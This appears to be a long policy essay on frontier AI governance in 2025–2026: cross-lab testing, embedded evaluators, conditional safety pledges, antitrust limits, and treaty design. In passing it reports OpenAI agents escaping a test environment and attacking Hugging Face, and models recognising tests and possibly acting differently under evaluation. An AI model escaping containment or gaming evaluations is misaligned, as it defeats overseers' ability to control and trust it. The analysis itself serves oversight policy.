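In summer 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's released models and published the results that August. Both relaxed some safeguards for the tests. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini for flattery, self-preservation, willingness to help with misuse, and attempts to undermine oversight. It found that o3 behaved at least as well as its own models overall, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with misuse.

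OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 on questions designed to provoke invented facts, and the Claude models declined to answer up to 70 percent of the time. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini declined less often and made more mistakes. Each company could now see how its models compared with the other's, without having to accept the other's view of how to balance caution against usefulness.

OpenAI cautioned that the results weren't a like-for-like comparison, because each company knew its own models far better than its rival's. The companies had also exposed little, since anyone could already buy access to the models.

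The same month, *Wired* reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude for breaking its terms of use, while promising to keep access open for benchmarking and safety tests. A company can use the same access to check a competitor's model for danger and to work out how to beat it.

### Government access before release

According to GCSP, developers would give the government up to 30 days of access to a frontier model before release under the American order of June 2026, which focuses on cybersecurity and rejects compulsory licensing. The government could therefore learn that a model is dangerous without gaining any power to stop its release. It could still warn the developer, or prepare hospitals and power companies for new kinds of attack.

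Thirty days would be generous by current standards. METR (2026) spent ten business days testing Claude Opus 5.5 before its September release, on five tasks and through the interface that customers use. METR worked unpaid, and Anthropic could review and edit the published summary.

Unlike a private evaluator, a government can compare a model's abilities with secret knowledge about real attacks. But an agency that discovers that a model can break into foreign networks has also found a useful weapon. Other governments would have reason to suspect that Washington was testing for its own benefit, and they would learn nothing from the tests unless it shared the results.

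### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access, as part of his wider proposal to slow AI development. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised similar access, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that such evaluators can observe a model during training, follow the decisions about it and talk to staff. Anthropic conceded that no standards yet existed for what evaluators should see or how they should report it.

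METR was the first to get this access. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported in October that six METR employees had desks, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' design. Anthropic withholds the design because evaluators may also work for other developers, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*.

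Anthropic gives evaluators three levels of access. At the lowest, evaluators such as SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, investigate a narrow subject and need approval to publish. At the middle level, evaluators see more and can publish without approval, although Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories. METR has the highest level, with access like an employee's and similar publication rights. It may publicly object to a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. These terms followed a dispute in which, according to Reuters, Anthropic and OpenAI wanted considerable control over what reviewers published.

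An earlier, separate study of Anthropic by METR gives some idea of what such access can produce. From 12 August to 29 October, METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, using data on training and computing power, results from unreleased models and interviews with staff. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

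Readers can't check most of the reasoning behind this figure. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reported that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could give others a roadmap for going faster.

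### Are the evaluators too close to the developers?

METR's critics point to its personal and financial ties. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* reports that METR gets some of its money from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that a financial auditor with such ties would have to step aside, that METR has too few staff, and that any authority it has over Anthropic lasts only as long as Anthropic allows.

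METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, though it accepts free use of their models. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's analysis of the risks from automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the company relied on a small and badly framed staff survey. The November finding that Anthropic had doubled its pace was also unwelcome, since it came while the company's chief executive was calling for a slowdown and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. METR's ties evidently haven't stopped it from criticising Anthropic, though nobody can tell what a more distant evaluator would have added.

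The charge is stronger against Accenture, the consulting firm that Anthropic chose in September. The American Conservative writes that Anthropic is paying Accenture $1 billion over five years, but in fact each company expects to invest at least that much. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence among the things an evaluator needs, yet Anthropic funds Accenture's evaluation work directly. More than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a letter saying that evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the developers they assess. Accenture appears to fail this test, because it formed a joint business group with Anthropic in December 2025 to bring Claude to corporate customers.

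Gyges's point about authority is the hardest to answer. Anthropic chooses its evaluators, decides what to redact and can end the arrangement. The right to protest a redaction helps, because a developer that hides too much will look bad, but it doesn't give anyone the missing evidence. A legal right of access and a common fund would remove much of the problem. Anthropic itself says the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

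A shared evaluator could also let rivals be tested without opening their systems to one another. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on the risk that AI agents inside the companies might act outside their developers' control. An American non-profit like METR could hardly play this role between the United States and China, because each side would want inspectors it had chosen or at least approved.

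### Chinese review before launch

China gives its regulators legal powers that METR lacks. A company that offers generative AI to the public in mainland China may have to pass a security assessment and file with the authorities before launch. Regulators can also inspect its training data and algorithms. Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, told The Indian Express that China's system differs from the embedded-evaluator model mainly in who gets access and when. Chinese guidance calls for developers to check safety during training, but no binding rule entitles an independent evaluator to work inside a laboratory on an ongoing basis.

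The timing of a review matters because a developer can use a model long before launching it. METR's November report describes three unreleased Anthropic models that finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Anthropic's staff were already using unreleased models to speed up their research. A review that starts when a company offers a service to the public, or 30 days of access before release, would miss this early use. Pre-launch review also covers open-weight models poorly, because publishing a model's weights may not count as providing a service.

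The Chinese approach has an advantage against dangers that arise when the public gets a model, such as help with fraud or weapons, because the state can refuse to permit its release. Dangers that arise inside the laboratory, such as an AI system escaping control or rapidly improving its successor, require someone to be present during development. Each country could learn from the other without slowing its own AI development.

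### Common evidence without a common value

Uncertainty about risk is one reason the parties' benefits are hard to compare, and testing reduces it. Suppose one government thinks there is a 75 percent chance that a new model could help a novice make a dangerous virus, and another puts the chance at 15 percent. They run a test that a dangerous model is nine times as likely to fail as a harmless one, and the model fails. By Bayes' rule, each government should multiply its odds by nine. The first government's odds rise from 3 to 27, a probability of 96 percent, and the second's rise from about 0.18 to 1.6, a probability of 61 percent. The first government's estimate is now less than twice the second's, down from five times before the test.

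This works only if both governments trust the test. If the second government believes that a dangerous model is just twice as likely to fail as a safe one, a failed test raises its estimate that the model is dangerous to only 26 percent. Governments that have already run the same tests on the same models have less reason to disagree about how reliable the tests are.

Careful people can draw different conclusions from the same evidence. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought the models might have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR had seen the private version of Anthropic's report and much other internal data, so the disagreement wasn't simply due to a lack of access.

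A test also cannot establish what lower risk is worth. Two governments that both estimated the risk at 61 percent would still have to bargain over how much each should give up to remove it.

### How testing can make agreement harder

A follower may learn more from shared testing than the leader does. In Gan's scenario, most of the follower's early progress comes from knowledge that spreads from the leader, and detailed test reports could spread more of it. Even METR's redacted report contains hints useful to a competitor deciding between more chips and better research tools. METR estimated that about 80 percent of Anthropic's acceleration came from using AI in research, and was confident that faster growth in computing power wasn't the cause.

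Evaluators can limit leaks by restricting who sees what. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, and even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the embedded team's work. These restrictions can fail. Better protection against leaks also usually means less public evidence for a finding, because the evidence outsiders need to check it would often help a rival too.

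Test results can also prevent a deal by showing who would win. Suppose two parties have an even chance of winning a race that is worth 10 to the winner and nothing to the loser. Racing is then worth 5 to each, so both would accept a limit worth 6 to each. If tests show that one party has a 90 percent chance of winning, racing is worth 9 to that party and it will refuse the limit. It might accept different terms, but the other party would be negotiating from a much weaker position. Parties who want a limit therefore have reason to settle its terms before they compare their best models.

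Finally, a model may behave differently when it is being tested. Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models to tell records of tests from records of ordinary use. Given one of each, the best model would pick out the test about 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for humans. A good result is less reassuring if the model recognised the test, although recognising a test doesn't mean that the model behaved better because of it. The problem is worse between rivals, because one party may suspect the other of training its model to pass. METR proposes to study incidents from developers' real internal use of AI, and whether training might hide signs of worse behaviour. This could help where tests are unreliable, but evaluators need deep access to do it, which makes leaks more likely.

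### When knowing the gap raises the risk

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, shows how information about rivals can make a race more dangerous. In its model, each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so taking more precautions lowers a team's chance of winning. The winner's AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

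Take two teams, set *μ* at 2, and suppose that each team considers losing as bad as a disaster. The model then gives these results:

| What the teams know | Winner's level of safety | Average risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, not even their own capability | 1 | 0% |
| Only their own capability | *c*/2 | 33% |
| Both capabilities | The size of its lead, up to 1 | 42% |

In the last row, the leader is sure to win only if its precautions set it back by no more than its lead. With a lead of 0.1, it takes almost no precautions, and the risk is 90 percent. It can be completely safe and still be sure to win if its lead is 1 or more.

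The average therefore combines two opposite effects. Publishing both teams' capabilities, rather than letting each team know only its own, raises the risk if the lead is smaller than two-thirds and lowers it if the lead is larger. Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager study the problem for states in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* and find that information about rivals' capabilities can also raise or lower the risk, depending on the conditions of the race.

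The simple model makes the strong assumptions that luck plays no part, that everyone knows exactly how much a precaution slows development, and that only the winner poses a danger. In the model, a laggard that knows it is behind drops every precaution, but this does no harm because the laggard never wins. In a real race, it might win by luck or cause an accident before anyone has won. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives experimental support for the concern about laggards, although an experiment can't reproduce the pressures on a government.

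Information about what rivals are doing has a different effect from information about what they can do. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models competing AI firms. When the risk of disaster is high enough relative to profits, each firm prefers to stop if and only if its rivals stop. If the firms can't observe one another well, the race becomes a war of attrition in which each holds out for the others to stop first. Parties can therefore benefit from showing that they have stopped a training run or kept a promised precaution, even if they keep their best models' scores private. In a close race, an evaluator could report whether a model passed an agreed safety test without publishing how capable it was.

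## Safety commitments among competing developers

A developer is more willing to hold back when it can see its rivals doing the same, but one developer has to promise first. Between 2024 and 2026, the leading developers made many promises to hold back. Most were conditional commitments, which apply only if a stated event occurs or enough other developers make the same promise.

### Two kinds of condition

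A capability trigger has the form "if a model can do X, we will do Y". Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, for example, requires additional safeguards when models reach stated levels of capability and risk, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

Developers who disagree about the future can still make the same promise to do Y if a model reaches X. Suppose doing Y means a loss of 3 units to a developer. A developer that sees a 10 percent chance of a model reaching X in the next two years expects to lose 0.3 units, and one that sees an 80 percent chance expects to lose 2.4. The sceptic expects to lose little by promising, and the worried developer gets a commitment that covers the case it fears. When a model approaches X, however, the loss becomes nearly certain, and the developer has reason to redefine X or to test for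 it half-heartedly.

A participation trigger has the form "we will do Y if enough others do". It protects a developer from being the only one to hold back. Some treaties work the same way, binding no one until a minimum number of members have joined. A promise can also combine a participation trigger with a capability trigger, so that a developer acts only if its model can do X and its rivals have promised the same.

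### Five developers and one contract

Suppose each of five developers can hold back, for instance by delaying a training run until its safeguards are ready. Each developer that holds back gives up 3 and lowers the danger for all five, which is worth 1 to each of them, including itself.

| Others that hold back | Result if this developer holds back | Result if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 0 |
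| 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 |

The five developers face a prisoner's dilemma. Each loses 2 by holding back, whatever the others do, so all five carry on and get 0, although each would get 2 if they all held back.

Now suppose the five developers can sign a contract that binds only if all of them sign. Signing is safe for each developer. If the other four sign, the developer gets 2 by signing and 0 by refusing. If any of the others refuses, the contract has no effect, so the developer loses nothing by having signed.

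Each developer has to compare only its own gain and loss. If a developer values one developer's restraint at *b* and loses *c* by holding back, both measured on its own scale, it gains from the contract when 5*b* is greater than *c*.

The drawback is that each developer can veto the contract. If one of them lost 6 instead of 3 by holding back, perhaps because it needs a new model to stay solvent, its net gain from the contract would be −1. It would refuse, and the other four would lose their gains. Even if each developer is 90 percent likely to be willing to sign, independently of the others, all five are willing only 59 percent of the time, but at least four are willing 92 percent of the time.

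It's tempting, then, to let four signatures suffice. Four signatories would get 4 − 3 = 1 each, which still beats 0. But the fifth developer would get 4 by staying out and only 2 by joining, so everyone would like to be the fifth. If they decide independently and each signs with probability *p*, a developer is indifferent between signing and staying out when

4*p*³(1 − *p*) + 2*p*⁴ = 4*p*⁴,

which gives *p* = 2/3. At least four of them then sign only 46 percent of the time, and each can expect about 0.8 instead of the 2 it would get from the unanimous contract.

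A contract that all five developers must sign has a related weakness. If one refuses, the other four would do better to write a new contract among themselves than to have none. A developer that foresees this will refuse, so the requirement works only if the four can convince the fifth that they won't sign a contract without it.

### From Seoul to the summer of 2026

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. The signatories included Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. Each promised to define thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risks below them. Each also agreed to publish its policy before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The commitments were a capability trigger, but each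 company chose its own thresholds and responses, and nobody had the authority to check compliance.

The companies only partly kept their promise to publish. In 2025 METR counted twelve companies with published policies. xAI published a draft in time for the Paris summit, then missed its own deadline for the final version by about three months. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing detailed safety information. Google said it was honouring them. The promise to stop is much harder to assess, because a company that sets its own thresholds and judges its own safeguards may never find itself in breach.

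Anthropic had gone further than most developers by promising to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it removed this pledge in February 2026. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The old pledge had applied regardless of what rivals did. The new condition makes sense in terms of the example, because a developer with a long lead loses little by pausing, while one without a lead bears the full loss from holding back alone. It also means that the pledge no longer applies in a close race, when developers are most tempted to skip precautions. In April 2025, OpenAI had similarly reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

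In June 2026 Anthropic pledged to slow down on the condition that every rival did the same, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical commentary on the company. The commentary dismisses the pledge as one Anthropic would never have to keep, since at least one rival would always refuse. Despite this veto problem, a pledge that requires no sacrifice unless everyone joins would be valuable if the others matched it.

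In July, senior employees of several leading laboratories signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development and calling on the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development. The statement later became evidence in a lawsuit, Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*.

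### Amodei's September essay and the replies

On 12 September Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which gave two reasons for urgency. The first was that AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors. The second was that in July about 1,200 OpenAI agents had escaped their test environment, and hundreds of them had then attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (figures from Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*). Amodei argued that even an extra year or two before models reached critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk if developers used the time well.

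The Indian Express article *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei's plan at length. Developers would first accept embedded evaluators. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek coordination with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei wrote that some forms of coordination on pace were "legally challenging" and would need government support.

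Sam Altman agreed the same day that the industry needed to "pace the frontier". Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. But according to Outlook India, Musk added that research was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026) recommends much the same policy, comparing AI models to new drugs, which companies develop freely but can't sell until the drugs pass safety tests. Outsiders can easily see whether a company has kept a promise about releases. But neither such a promise nor a review before launch covers the internal use of models, which was Amodei's first concern.

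President Trump rejected the call for slower progress. China's Global Times described it as an attempt to preserve American dominance, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Four rival developers had agreed that progress should be slower, but none of their public replies set a limit, a date or a number of participants. Except for the promises on evaluators, outsiders could not have said what would count as breaking these commitments.

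### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is a single page, and The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* reproduces most of its text. Each company promises four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models during training and deployment, and keep them from hacking other systems;
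- an internal team that checks these controls;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of its board that receives the auditors' reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The companies also promise to meet to develop common standards. According to the text, it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later.

The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), though Trump called it "morally binding". It also names no common auditor or test method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reported that the heads of Microsoft, AMD and other companies attended the ceremony without signing.

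The accord contains neither kind of trigger. The six companies promise to keep these controls "regardless of whether this is required", so a signatory can't use the others' conduct as an excuse. In this respect the accord is firmer than the pledges of February and June. The companies could make an unconditional promise because keeping it requires little sacrifice. Controls that stop a model from hacking strangers also protect the company from lawsuits and lost customers, so it has reason to adopt them even if its rivals don't. Stopping when safeguards are inadequate would be a greater sacrifice, and here the accord is weaker than the Seoul commitments because nothing in its four layers obliges a company to do so.

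### The proposals of 30 November

Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined federal legislation based on five principles: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI building its own successors without people), and pacing of the frontier. Amodei again rejected a complete halt as infeasible and undesirable.

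Under the proposal described in UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), developers would assess risks before each new training run, before using a model internally, and before releasing it. Government agencies or licensed auditors would test models, and a regulator could prohibit the release of a dangerous one. After training a significantly more powerful model, a developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later models. The regulator could extend the wait, and safety work would be exempt. To control the pace of frontier development, Amodei prefers a capability trigger to a cap on computing power. Developers could not train or deploy models above certain capability thresholds without adequate safeguards.

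Anthropic also took some steps alone. It postponed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, a delay Amodei called "very substantial", and was moving more than 100 employees to safety work, according to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). It also required itself to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on stronger ones.

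The difference between 14 days and 60 to 90 days is what one would expect from the five-developer example. If a developer finished a significantly stronger model every 120 days, a 14-day wait would leave it 106 days to use each model for research before the next arrived, while a wait of 60 to 90 days would leave only 30 to 60. It could still use its older models during the wait. Anthropic bears a small burden alone and asks for a law that would impose a larger one on every American frontier developer. A law doesn't need every developer's consent, and it prevents any of them from opting out while benefiting from the others' restraint, though it can't bind developers abroad.

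Tech Trenches objects that outsiders can't verify the six-week delay, because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the run begin. Anthropic had also disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its prospectus on 26 October, before it presented the delay as a safety measure. Tech Trenches concedes that the schedule probably did change, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Anthropic will decide for itself when its safeguards are good enough to proceed and which research counts as safety work during the 14 days.

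A law alone would not remove this problem. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi supports independent audits of risk reports but doubts that anyone could write reporting requirements that an unwilling company couldn't game. He notes that Anthropic already has one framework for California's AI law and a separate policy of its own.

OpenAI answered within hours. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, propose limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Developers could raise these limits as safety methods improve, but would have to show adequate safeguards to pass each threshold. The first test would be whether people can still monitor what a model is doing. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, OpenAI complained that it was making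 major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards, and said that its pause in September had come at a "real competitive cost".

OpenAI favours using perplexity, together with other evaluations, to measure the thresholds. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, which it processes in pieces called tokens, and a lower figure is better. A model that always gives the correct next token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4. According to UA.News, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that laboratories calculate perplexity differently.

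Perplexities of different developers' models can't be compared directly, partly because the models divide text differently. Suppose two models both give a certain page a total probability of 2⁻⁵⁰⁰, so that they predict it equally well. If the first divides the page into 250 tokens, its perplexity is 2^(500/250) = 4. If the second divides it into 200, its perplexity is 2^(500/200), or about 5.7. Developers could correct for this by counting per character and agreeing on a test text, which they would have to keep secret so that nobody trained on it. Even then, perplexity would be a poor measure of what a model can do with tools or a long time to think.

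OpenAI's proposal leaves out what the government would do and what would happen to a company that exceeded the limits. Without a law, the developers would have to agree on the limits among themselves, and that may be illegal in the United States.

### Where antitrust law draws the line

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A developer may slow its own work for any reason, but if five competitors agree to slow down, a court may see this as an agreement among producers to restrict output.

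Good intentions are a weak defence to an antitrust claim. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that their ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe structures. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because Congress, not competitors, must decide whether competition in a field is too dangerous. Competitors may still jointly ask Congress for a law that restrains them all.

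Four subscribers to AI services relied on this prohibition when they sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI (Musk's xAI) and Google in a federal court in California on 18 September. In *Buist v. Anthropic*, they allege that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, which would leave subscribers with less for their money. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, explains that they build the case from public statements, treating Amodei's essay as the offer and his rivals' replies as the acceptance. Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver, and Altman had replied that OpenAI wouldn't wait for one. The plaintiffs cite this exchange as proof that the companies knew the antitrust risk and went ahead.

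The plaintiffs accept that each company is free to slow down on its own or ask for legislation, and they don't claim that the safety concerns are fake. They seek an injunction and treble damages (three times the loss they can prove) on behalf of paying subscribers nationwide. When Stan wrote on 20 September, only the complaint had been filed, and no court had ruled on it.

The plaintiffs' strongest evidence is probably that OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, though much depends on what they discussed. Agreeing in public that slower progress would be wise is different from agreeing on a limit. Subscribers may also struggle to show that they lost anything, because Anthropic released new models on 22 September and 9 November. But if the plaintiffs' theory is right, even a public participation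 trigger, in which a company promises to pause if its rivals do, is risky because a rival can accept it as an offer.

American antitrust officials think that companies can cooperate on safety under existing law. Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, invited laboratories to bring him their concerns, and the department was considering new guidance. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, said that legitimate safety collaboration needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson was more suspicious: "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging." A legal analysis published by Mondaq collects these statements and identifies the most important distinction as the one between sharing safety information and agreeing on the pace of development.

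| What developers do | Antitrust risk in the United States |
|---|---|
| Share attack methods, vulnerabilities, incident reports or defences | Low, if they leave out prices, costs and plans |
| Test models together | Usually low, if they need to cooperate to do it |
| Slow down individually, without consulting rivals | Low |
| Ask Congress together for a limit | Low |
| Agree on release dates, training investment, capabilities or the pace of progress | High |

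The first row is modeled on a 2014 joint statement in which the two federal antitrust agencies explained that companies could normally share technical information about cyber threats. It would be easy to extend the statement to AI incidents but harder to extend it to the pace of development, because it reassured companies by dealing with technical data and not output or strategy.

An antitrust agency can say that it won't prosecute, but it can't create an exemption, and its guidance doesn't prevent private plaintiffs from suing. Existing statutes such as the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which softens the antitrust rules for joint research, offer only partial protection, according to Holland & Knight. Congress would have to pass a full exemption, and Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to one.

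Antitrust law therefore favours unilateral promises, which work least well. A developer can safely adopt a capability trigger alone, but it then bears the whole burden of holding back. A contract among five developers would spread that burden, but it is the sort of agreement the Sherman Act targets. Only legislation can solve this problem, either by setting a limit for all developers or by giving them an exemption that lets them agree on one.

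### The case that pacing is a cartel

The five-developer example would describe a price-fixing cartel equally well. Cartel members also gain if all of them hold back, and each would gain more by cheating. The table includes only the developers' gains and leaves out the effects on their customers.

The American Conservative argues against Amodei that frontier developers spend enormous sums on training because they fear that a rival will overtake them, and that if everyone slows down, the incumbents can cut this spending and keep their positions. The magazine compares evaluators inside each company to the published freight rates that American railways once lobbied for, which revealed any railway that secretly undercut the others. It also recalls that during the Depression Gerard Swope, the president of General Electric, proposed government-backed trade associations to keep prices high, with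 a threshold of 50 employees that spared small firms.

The rules could also shut out new competitors. Auditors, secure facilities and resident evaluators cost about the same for a small developer as for a large one. If compliance costs $20 million a year, that is 0.1 percent of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion and 40 percent for one that earns $50 million. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* cites the economist George Stigler's argument that industries generally acquire regulation for their own benefit. In October a draft bill that Anthropic was promoting in Congress leaked, and one of the company's lobbyists promised to revise it, including the provisions on whether federal rules would override state laws.

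According to UA.News, the economist Alex Tabarrok replies that capture normally happens slowly and out of sight, whereas the public is following this debate and is already wary of the industry. The leaked bill weakens his reply, because Anthropic had evidently drafted some of its proposals in private, though the promise to revise the bill suggests that exposure helped. Under Amodei's published principles, states could also impose stricter rules, and complying with the law wouldn't shield a company from liability for harm, both of which an industry seeking protection would want to avoid.

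A rule can enrich incumbents and still prevent a catastrophe, so their motives don't determine whether it is a good one. It's more useful to ask whom each part burdens. The 60- to 90-day wait applies only to models significantly more powerful than their predecessors, and would burden the leaders most, because they gain most from using such models in research. Audits and embedded evaluators could overwhelm a small company. Legislators could require them only for developers near the frontier and pay for them from a common fund, to which each developer contributes in proportion to its revenue. If the $20 billion company paid $20 million, the small one would pay $50,000.

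## How the parties negotiate and decide

Governments have no legislature above them that can impose one limit on them all, as a national legislature can on developers in its country. They therefore have to decide for themselves who takes part, what they discuss, how they make offers and vote, and when the agreement becomes binding. These choices can determine whether they reach a deal, even if nobody's interests change. Some procedures let the parties avoid comparing benefits, while others bring the comparison back in another form, such as a dispute over voting weights.

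### Five features of treaty design

Political scientists have a standard account of how governments make these choices. Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal (2001), in *The Rational Design of International Institutions*, argue that governments shape treaties and organisations deliberately, to fit the problem they face. They separate five features: membership (who belongs), scope (which issues the agreement covers), centralisation (whether a common body does the work), control (who decides, and by what vote) and flexibility (how the terms can change). Their theory explains differences in these features by the problems the parties have to solve:

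| Problem | Expected design | Where it arises in frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong temptation to cheat | Restricted membership, wider scope, more centralisation | Compute limits |
| Sharp disagreement over who gets what | Wider membership and scope, more flexibility | Leader against follower |
| Uncertainty about the state of the world | More centralisation, more flexibility, stronger individual control | Nobody knows what the next models will be able to do |
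| Many parties | Wider scope, more centralisation, weaker individual control, less flexibility | A treaty open to all countries |

Widening an agreement's scope to more issues helps when the parties disagree over shares, because it gives them more to trade. A government that can't foresee what the agreement may later require will want individual control, such as a veto.

The theory implies that a compute limit should have few members because parties are tempted to cheat, but many members because they disagree over shares. It doesn't establish which consideration matters more. In the same issue of the journal, Alexander Wendt also objected that explaining why governments chose a design in the past is different from knowing which one they should choose next, and that governments care about what seems legitimate as well as what works. The framework is most useful as a list of decisions that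 negotiators might otherwise make without realising it.

### A small core or everyone

A small group can agree on a text faster, and later members have to accept rules they didn't write. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade began with 23 countries in 1947, and its successor, the World Trade Organization, has more than 160 members.

The United States took this route in November 2026, when it signed the San Francisco Declaration with nine partners: Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. In the text, reproduced in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), the signatories call the protection of AI supply chains a shared endeavour and promise working groups, including one on AI security. Governments could sign it easily because it required almost nothing of them. It contains no limit on training, no voting rule and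 no entry-into-force condition, and a footnote lets participants read "super intelligence" as "artificial intelligence" if they prefer.

The ten belong to Pax Silica, a larger American-led initiative on technology supply chains. According to Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, the initiative has grown to 24 countries plus the European Union and Taiwan, though critics call it unfocused and note that it binds nobody. The core lacked Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, and the Netherlands, home to the only company that makes the most advanced machines for printing them. The Netherlands was expected to sign a week later with Germany, Sweden and the European Commission, according to Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026).

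China is the harder case because it has little reason to join a group that exists partly to keep technology from hostile states. VOA reported that China's foreign ministry said it opposed closed and exclusive groups, and Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) accused the ten of blockading the AI supply chain. A core of allies can coordinate export controls, but it can't grow into an agreement that binds both leading powers to a compute limit.

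Britain chose to seek a wider agreement through the G20. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for a "Manchester Compact" on AI, which he hopes the group will adopt when Britain leads it in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office, in *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026), lists four guardrails: people can tell when AI goes wrong and step in; developers are open about risks and report incidents; independent experts can check developers; and AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of bad actors. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that Demis Hassabis endorsed the call the same day.

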